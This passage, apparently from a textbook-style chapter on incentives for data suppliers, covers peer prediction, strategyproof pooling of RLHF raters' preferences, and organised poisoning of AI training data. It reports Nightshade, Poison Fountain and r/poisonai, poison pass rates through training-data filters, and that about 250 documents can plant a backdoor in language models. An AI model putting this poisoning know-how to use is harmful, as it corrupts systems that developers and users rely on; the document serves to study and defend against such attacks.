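Many suppliers don't care what the learned rule predicts. An annotator who is paid per label may just want to finish quickly. Cai, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2014), in *Optimum Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources*, designed payments for such workers. A worker receives

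c − d × (worker's report − prediction from the other workers' data)²,

where the buyer sets c and d in advance.

Suppose a worker estimates a house price, and effort costing the worker €e gives an estimate with error variance 100/e. The prediction from the other workers' data has error variance 1. If the errors are independent, the expected squared gap between the estimate and the prediction is 100/e + 1. If the payment in euros is c minus d times the squared gap, with c = 44 and d = 4, the worker does best by putting in €20 of effort.

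| Effort | Error variance | Expected payment | Payment minus effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | 10 | €0 | −€10 |
| €20 | 5 | €20 | €0 |
| €40 | 2.5 | €30 | −€10 |

This is true however careless the other workers are, because their errors lower the worker's pay by the same amount at every level of effort. The buyer sets d so that the worker's best choice is the desired effort, and c so that the payment just covers the cost of that effort. Cai and colleagues proved that, for linear regression and several other methods, the buyer does as well as if she could dictate everyone's effort and pay only its cost.

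To set c and d, the buyer must know how each worker's accuracy depends on effort. The workers' errors must also be independent. If all the workers copy the same wrong price from a website, their reports will match and they will be paid well for almost no effort. The model also assumes that workers report the estimates they actually obtained.

### Scoring answers against other people's answers

Peer prediction rewards people for answers that help predict other people's answers, so the buyer doesn't need to know the truth. The simplest form, output agreement, pays two raters when they give the same answer. Suppose they judge whether online comments are toxic, and their honest opinions are distributed as follows:

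| | Second rater: toxic | Second rater: acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: toxic | 20% | 10% |
| First rater: acceptable | 10% | 60% |

If the first rater finds a comment toxic, the second agrees with probability 20/30, or 67%, and if she finds it acceptable, he agrees with probability 86%. She therefore does best by answering honestly if he does, and at €1 per agreement they earn 80 cents per comment on average. But if both mark every comment "acceptable" without reading it, they always agree and earn €1 per comment. Neither could gain by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium too.

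The repair is to subtract the rate at which the raters agree on *different* comments.

| Raters' behaviour | Agreement on the same comment | Agreement on different comments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 80% | 58% | 0.22 |
| One honest, one always "acceptable" | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Both always "acceptable" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Two raters could also score 0.22 by both swapping the labels, but they would have to arrange this in advance.

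The repaired score also rewards honest reports of unusual opinions. Suppose two raters agree that 5% of comments are toxic, and each finds another 10% toxic that the other finds acceptable. When a rater finds a comment toxic, she expects the other to agree only a third of the time, so output agreement rewards her for calling it acceptable. Under the repaired score, "toxic" earns her 33% − 15%, or 0.18, on average, while "acceptable" earns −0.18.

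Dasgupta and Ghosh introduced this repair for two possible answers in 2013. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) extended it to more answers with a method called correlated agreement, which treats two answers as agreeing if they occur together on the same task more often than chance would predict. No other equilibrium pays more than honesty, and answering without looking at the task pays strictly less. But some lies may pay as much as honesty. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) shows that honesty pays strictly more if no two answers have the same pattern of positive and negative correlations with the other rater's answers. If "rude" and "hateful" have the same pattern, a rater can use one for the other without losing money.

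There is little evidence that such payments make people more honest in practice, partly because most of the methods are hard to explain to participants. Gao, Mao and colleagues ran the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction in *Trick or Treat* (2014). Participants often coordinated on uninformative answers under peer prediction, although most people were honest without it. Scores can also vary a lot by chance, which matters if they determine pay or grades. In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes simulated several methods on three million assessments by students on the edX course platform and found that correlated agreement gave less variable scores than the other methods.

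### Annotators who hand the task to a language model

Raters can easily use language models to coordinate without communicating. Two raters who paste every question into the same chatbot will agree much more often on the same question than on different ones, so even correlated agreement pays them well. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that as many as 40% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used language models to cheat on a summarising task. Software that detects machine-written prose can't catch this kind of cheating when raters answer with a single click.

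In their solution, the buyer also puts the questions to a language model, and compares agreement only among questions the model answered the same way. Where the buyer's model answered "acceptable", two raters who copy a similar model will nearly always answer "acceptable" too. They agree about as often on different questions as on the same one, so their score is close to zero. Honest raters still agree more often on the same question than on different ones, because they notice things that the model's answer doesn't reflect.

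Zhang and colleagues tested this on real labels for 3,459 social media comments and 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers. They replaced some of the workers with simulated workers who copied GPT-4, answered at random, or nearly always gave the most common answer. Each of these three groups made up at most 20% of the workers. The table shows how often a real worker scored higher than a simulated cheater, where 50% is no better than chance.

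| Task | Output agreement | Correlated agreement | Correlated agreement, adjusted for the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatefulness | 66% | 84% | 85% |
| Offensiveness | 80% | 92% | 94% |
| Toxicity | 60% | 89% | 91% |
| Chatbot comparisons | 65% | 70% | 85% |

The adjustment made little difference for the comments but helped a lot with the chatbot comparisons. In the worst tenth of trials on those comparisons, correlated agreement scored 43% or less, so it ranked cheaters above real workers more often than not. The adjusted method scored 77% or less in its worst tenth.

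The tests favoured the method in some ways. The cheaters used the same model as the buyer, and answers from a model other than the buyer's were often harder to separate from human ones. The cheaters also copied the model's answer to every question. Someone who forms an honest opinion and then blends it with the model's answer might go undetected. The tests used GPT-4 and older or smaller models. The method would fail against a newer model whose answers correlate with people's as closely as people's do with each other.

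Chatbot companies can also collect preferences from unpaid users, who may click carelessly. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes occasionally showing users answers from two models, one known to be better, and giving more weight to those who tend to prefer the better model's answers. This could also reduce the influence of people who honestly prefer the weaker model's style. Peer prediction can score both people and language models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) rates a model by how much its answers help a second model predict a third model's answers.

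### Sharing data between organisations

When organisations pool data, the reward can be a better estimate instead of money. Suppose nine hospitals want to estimate a drug's average effect. Each patient tested costs c, and with M patients the estimate has variance σ²/M. A hospital working alone would minimise

σ²/M + cM,

which gives M = σ/√c. Say this is 100 patients. If the hospitals share everything, each one's benefit from testing another patient depends only on the total so far. Once they have tested 100 between them, no hospital has a reason to test more. For the group as a whole, the benefit counts nine times, so the best total is √9 = 3 times as large, or 300 patients. Free-riding therefore leaves the nine hospitals with no more data than one would have collected alone.

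Requiring each hospital to submit data from 33 patients doesn't solve the problem, because a hospital can invent the data. The fake records don't have to make its own estimate less accurate, since it knows which ones they are and can subtract them from the pooled average.

A better approach is to compare each hospital's data with everyone else's, and add noise to the estimate it receives in proportion to the difference. Like the payments of Cai and colleagues, this rewards collecting real data. The average of more genuine patients tends to be closer to the truth, and so to the other hospitals' averages. A hospital that tests five patients and invents 28 more around their average gets no closer than it would with the five alone. But a hospital whose patients genuinely differ will also receive a worse estimate, and if most hospitals invent data based on the same published figure, the honest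 ones will receive the noisier estimates.

Organisations that can't share records sometimes use federated learning, in which each one trains on its own data and shares only its model. *Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) applies correlated agreement here by treating the models' predictions as the answers to compare. Buyers can also free-ride on each other. In the market studied in *Competitive Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources* (2019), several buyers offer payments to the same sources and all receive the data, so one buyer can benefit from effort that another paid for.

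### Strategic raters of language models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers, and developers train a language model to give answers people would prefer. Raters who disagree about politics, or about how cautious a chatbot should be, have a reason to exaggerate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the usual way of pooling their choices can act like the Borda count, a voting system in which people can help their favourite by ranking its strongest rival last.

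*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters. The first cares only about directness and the second only about caution. Answer A has half a unit of each, while answer B has three quarters of a unit of directness and no caution.

| | Value of A | Value of B | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater, honest | 0.5 | 0.75 | |
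| Second rater, honest | 0.5 | 0 | |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 | A |
| First rater, pretending to dislike caution | 0 | 0.75 | |
| Total after the lie | 0.5 | 0.75 | B |

The first rater's feigned dislike of caution cancels out the second rater's real preference, and she gets the answer she wanted.

A single rater can do much more damage when there are many raters. Kleine Buening and colleagues constructed a case in which one rater pretends to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody, which makes the model choose an answer that is almost worthless to everyone. Even the rater who lied gains very little. The case is extreme, because the other raters' preferences are so weak that all of them together barely match the strongest preference one person can report.

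They also proved that with k raters, any strategyproof method, meaning one that prevents manipulation completely, can give a result k times worse than the best one. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. Under this theorem, a strategyproof voting rule with at least three possible outcomes must follow one voter, unless something about the voters' preferences is known in advance. Suppose each of 100 raters has a favourite answer that is worth 1 to that rater and almost nothing to the others, and all of them value a compromise at 0.99. Following one rater, even one picked by lottery, gives a total value of about 1, compared with 99 for the compromise.

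To avoid this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the model can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently, for instance by becoming more direct without becoming less cautious. The two-rater example doesn't meet this condition, because A and B are the only choices. Their method then works as follows:

1. Estimate from each rater's choices how much that rater values each feature, with a margin of error.
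2. Take the median value of each feature across raters.
3. Choose the behaviour that does best in the worst case within the margins of error.

If the estimates were exact, no rater could gain by lying, because exaggeration doesn't move a median. Estimation errors in real data can change which side of zero a median falls on, which leaves a small incentive to lie. This incentive is at most of order √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater. The bound is larger when a rater's comparisons cover the model's possible behaviour poorly.

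The loss in quality is at most of order

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

again leaving out a factor for coverage. More comparisons reduce only the second term. Going from 100 raters to 400 halves the first term but quadruples the second, unless each rater makes 16 times as many comparisons.

The first term also relies on the median preference approaching the average as the number of raters grows, which is plausible only if preferences are spread fairly evenly around the average. If 60% of raters slightly dislike a feature and 40% like it a lot, the median rule will suppress it however many raters there are, even though including it would give a higher total value.

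Payments are another option. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes work that applies VCG-style payments to fine-tuning when several parties want different behaviour from one model. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoided payments because such schemes are often impractical.

Later work found more exactly strategyproof methods by setting aside the problem of estimating preferences from noisy choices. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, assume that each person reports a full set of preferences. They show that a method is strategyproof exactly when it is equivalent to offering each person a menu of outcomes that depends only on the others' reports, then delivering that person's favourite from the menu. One person's favourite may rule out another's, so the difficulty is finding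 menus that let everyone receive their favourite at once.

One method that works is to hold a separate vote on every pair of answers the model will have to choose between. Exaggeration is useless because only the direction of each vote counts. Another is to pick one person at random and follow that person's preferences. The developer doesn't have to run a lottery, because a single model can give everyone the same expected benefit, or come as close to it as desired. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that ordinary RLHF has this effect in the special case where raters always choose consistently and each supplies the same share of the labels on every kind of question. Neither method accounts for how strongly people feel, so 51 people with a slight preference can outvote 49 with a strong one.

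All these methods assume that raters have real preferences to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up an answer on the spot, especially to questions about values. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from RLHF data, the majority judgment of whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. A payment or voting rule can remove the reason to lie, but it can't give a settled view to a rater who doesn't have one.

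## Which suppliers of bad data can be deterred

Strategyproof rules and payments deter only suppliers who respond to incentives and take part under a single identity. The designer must also know what these suppliers want, and they must be able to get it from accurate predictions on their own cases. A shop manager who wants the right number of coats meets these conditions, but the artists and activists who now organise to spoil AI training data often don't.

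### Poisoning as protest

Nightshade, a tool that Ben Zhao's research group released in 2024, slightly alters images so that a picture of a cat, for example, still looks normal to people but has the features of a dog to an AI model. Zhao told Communications of the ACM that a model trained on enough of these images would draw a dog when asked for a cat. He wants to make it too risky for companies to train on unlicensed work.

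The Poison Fountain project, launched in January 2026, declares that it wants to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", which it regards as a threat to the human species (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). Website owners who join it send AI crawlers to a feed that generates new false text and faulty code for every request. One participant argued that regulation can't stop a technology that has already spread worldwide.

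Members of r/poisonai, a Reddit community created the same month, post absurd false news. According to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*, they want to show how readily AI models present falsehoods as fact. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's search assistant told users that Trump and Vice President Vance had died of rabies. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that the assistant cited a false news article and that DuckDuckGo corrected the answer. The citation suggests that the assistant found the article while answering, so the incident doesn't show that anyone had changed a model through its training data.

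Supporters see these campaigns as part of a tradition of protest. Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI* (2026) compares them to the bus boycott that followed Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her seat, and to hotel workers who put salt in sugar bowls. The salt is the closer comparison, because poisoned data, like the salt, works only if nobody notices it. Thomson suggests seeing data poisoning as a response to an intrusion on the moral rights of artists and users.

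Critics object that the damage would fall on other people. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of "a huge risk of collateral damage", and a programmer who relied on a poisoned model could end up with faulty software. Wilkowski (2026) doubts in *AI poisoning* that such methods count as resistance to the exploitation of creative work. Critics also object that tarpits, which trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, waste electricity. A tarpit developer quoted in Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* replied that AI companies would use enormous amounts of power anyway.

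### How much of the poison gets through

There is some evidence on how much of the poison gets through data filters, but little on what it does to models. For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had three people check 322 documents from Poison Fountain's feed, and 68% contained false facts, broken logic or misused programming tools. The researchers then ran the feed's output through public pipelines that developers use to filter training data. The feed's code passed 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for ordinary code from GitHub. The table shows how much text passed three other pipelines.

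| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

The filters reject Poison Fountain's text mostly because of its format. One rule requires most words to contain a letter, and it removes real technical documentation even more often than it removes Poison Fountain's text.

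However, little of the poison had reached Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies web pages for many training sets. It stored only 14 documents from the project's own feed in the first half of 2026, and had no record of the one independent site that Zhang and colleagues checked. They didn't train a model on the feed's output, so its effect on models is unknown.

Fourteen documents are unlikely to do the general damage that the project aims to do. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models on different amounts of poison and measured how well they predicted clean text. The loss of quality rose roughly as a power of the poisoned share of the training data. Adding clean data therefore dilutes this kind of damage, unlike a simple backdoor, for which about 250 documents were enough at every model size tested.

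The evidence for Nightshade is stronger. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which fewer than 100 altered images corrupted an image generator's response to a prompt. They also cite later work in which such protections worked less well when developers adapted their training or simply enlarged the images before training.

### What the supplier wants

Poison Fountain's aim is public, but knowing it doesn't help the designer of a strategyproof rule. When the three managers expect to sell 0, 2 and 10 coats, the forecast is the median, 2. If the second manager wants the forecast to fail, she can report 1,000 and raise it to 10. The rule rewards honesty only with an accurate forecast, which a saboteur doesn't want.

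Nightshade's users don't gain from accurate predictions either, but many of them want something a developer can provide. A developer could remove much of the reason to poison images by paying for them or by respecting artists' requests to leave their work out. This would not satisfy artists who oppose image generators altogether.

Some suppliers want a particular answer, whether or not it is accurate. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reported that peptide sellers had spammed a Reddit community to influence what chatbots say. If a learner took the median of ratings, a seller would gain nothing by exaggerating its praise, but its biased opinion would still count as one vote.

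The designer often can't tell what a supplier wants. The same false post could come from a protester, a joker or a company. Robbie Ford, a media researcher quoted in AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), said of such efforts that "it might be poisoning, or it might be a brand campaign".

### One person with many accounts

The company knows how many shops it has, so a manager can't invent another one to get a second vote. On the open web, anyone can pose as many suppliers. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found content in Common Crawl from the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of pieces of propaganda. Poison Fountain can also appear under many names, because each participating website serves the feed from its own address. The feed rarely serves the same text twice, so a developer can't easily link the sites by looking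 for identical text.

A supplier can manipulate the median with fake accounts, even though the median is group strategyproof. Suppose the third manager, who wants 10 coats, opens two more accounts and reports 10 from each. The reports are now 0, 2, 10, 10 and 10, and the median rises from 2 to 10. Group strategyproofness only rules out gains from false reports by a fixed list of suppliers. She gained by adding accounts to that list, and all three of her accounts report the number she wants.

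The median limits the damage from a small number of fake accounts. With 101 genuine suppliers, ten fake accounts can move it by only five places in the ordering. But this tolerates fake accounts rather than deterring them, and it depends on a cap on their share. A designer can enforce a cap by verifying identities or by making each account expensive, though verification can exclude honest people who need to stay anonymous.

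### Audits and penalties

A designer can also punish lying directly. An audit deters a supplier when

chance of detection × penalty > gain from lying.

Suppose a manager gains €500 by inflating a request and would lose a €3,000 bonus if caught. To deter the manager, the chance of detection must be above 500/3,000, or 16.7%. If an audit exposes 80% of inflated requests, the company has to audit more than 20.8% of requests.

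In practice it has to audit more, because an honest forecast can also turn out too high. If audits wrongly condemn 10% of honest requests, a manager who stops lying reduces the chance of punishment in an audit only from 80% to 10%. The condition becomes

audit rate × (80% − 10%) × €3,000 > €500,

which requires an audit rate above 23.8%. At that rate, false accusations cost honest managers an average of €71 per request.

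Random checks deter bulk cheating much better than small attacks. If an annotator falsifies 10% of a large set of labels, a random check of 50 labels has a 99.5% chance of including at least one false label. But if an attacker hides 250 poisoned documents among a million, a random check of 1,000 documents has only a 22% chance of including a poisoned one, and the checker still has to recognise it as poisoned.

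The supplier must also have something to lose. An employer or a buyer of labels can write audits into a contract and withhold pay, or require a deposit. A website has less power to enforce its terms of use, because a banned user can often open a new account. Reddit forbids AI-generated content that deliberately misleads people about real events, but a spokesperson told AdNews that it had taken no action against r/poisonai because the community "is clearly satire".

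Some legal sanctions exist, but they fit protest poisoning poorly. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally damage a computer without authorisation by knowingly transmitting information, and it defines damage to include harm to the integrity of data. It is unclear whether this covers false text that people put on their own websites and that a crawler collects uninvited. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems put the burden on developers instead, calling for measures against data poisoning where appropriate but setting no penalty for the poisoner.

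Even a clear law would deter some suppliers more than others. A company that sells peptides can weigh a fine against its profits. Someone who believes that AI threatens humanity may accept a severe penalty, and a foreign propaganda network may be out of reach of the courts. Developers can still exclude such suppliers' data if they can find the source. Zhang and colleagues used Reddit posts to find three sources of poison or tarpit pages in Common Crawl. But 88.5% of the poison or tarpit pages they found there came from two other sites, which no post in their data had disclosed.

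### Rules that reward honesty and resist attack

Real groups of suppliers may include honest, self-interested and hostile people, and the median can handle all three at once. It is strategyproof whatever the other suppliers report, so hostile suppliers give self-interested ones no new reason to lie.

Suppose 100 people each report a number, and their true values follow a bell curve. Sixty are always honest, 30 are self-interested and ten are hostile. If the 30 see that lying can't help them and so report honestly, the corruption rate falls from 40% to 10%. Even if all ten hostile reports are enormous, the median is only about 0.14 standard deviations too high, as in the example of the false heights. It would be 0.97 too high if the self-interested people reported enormous numbers too. But in the laboratory test by Perote and colleagues, many students misreported even when it couldn't help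 them, so a real rule might not achieve the full reduction.

Absolute-loss regression keeps only part of this double protection. It gives self-interested suppliers no reason to falsify their labels, but a hostile supplier who can also invent inputs may be able to control the fitted line. For a line through the origin, the fitted slope is a weighted median of each example's label divided by its input, and the weight is the size of the input. If 100 genuine inputs lie between 1 and 10, their weights add up to at most 1,000. A single false example with an input of 2,000 outweighs them all and sets the slope, so the designer has to verify the inputs.

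Chen and colleagues left open a related problem, in which strategic suppliers control only a small part of the data and the learner doesn't know which part. A rule that used the fact that most of the data is honest might be more accurate than one that treats every supplier as a potential liar.

When suppliers each report several numbers, such as the gradients of a model they are training together, designers often combine the reports using their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A colluding minority cannot move this point arbitrarily far. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) examines whether suppliers also do best by reporting honestly.

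In general, the geometric median doesn't deter raters from misreporting their preferences. Suppose three raters choose how direct and how cautious a chatbot should be, and their ideal levels are (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1,000, 0). If all three report honestly, the geometric median is about (0.29, 0.50), which is 0.58 from the second rater's ideal. If she instead reports (0, 1.5), it moves to about (0.43, 0.75), which is 0.50 from her ideal. El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved that in the worst case a lie can shrink the distance between the median and the liar's ideal by any factor.

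The temptation is usually smaller when there are many suppliers. If their reports come independently from a smooth distribution with at least five coordinates, there is a limit on how much one more supplier can gain. The limit depends on Λ, which compares how strongly the other reports resist a pull in the most resistant direction and in the least resistant one. A lie can shrink the distance by a factor of at most about

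(1 + Λ) / (2√Λ).

This value is 1 when Λ is 1, so lying gains almost nothing, but it rises to 1.25 when Λ is 4 and to about 5 when Λ is 100. Λ is large when people disagree much more about one issue than about the others. A strategic supplier then does best to play down the other issues. If everyone does this, the reports become even more polarised and the reward for lying grows. Rescaling the coordinates before taking the median can reduce the problem, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues left open whether a suitable scale always exists.

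Taking a separate median for each coordinate is strategyproof, though not group strategyproof. In the chatbot example it gives (0, 0), and the second rater can't get a better result by lying. But this method can give absurd results. If three people each want to spend a whole budget on a different project, the median for every project is zero, whereas the geometric median gives each project a third of the money.

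One of the geometric median's guarantees limits the damage from a hostile minority, and the other limits what a single self-interested supplier can gain when the remaining reports are independent. Neither covers a group in which some suppliers attack together while others adjust their reports in response.
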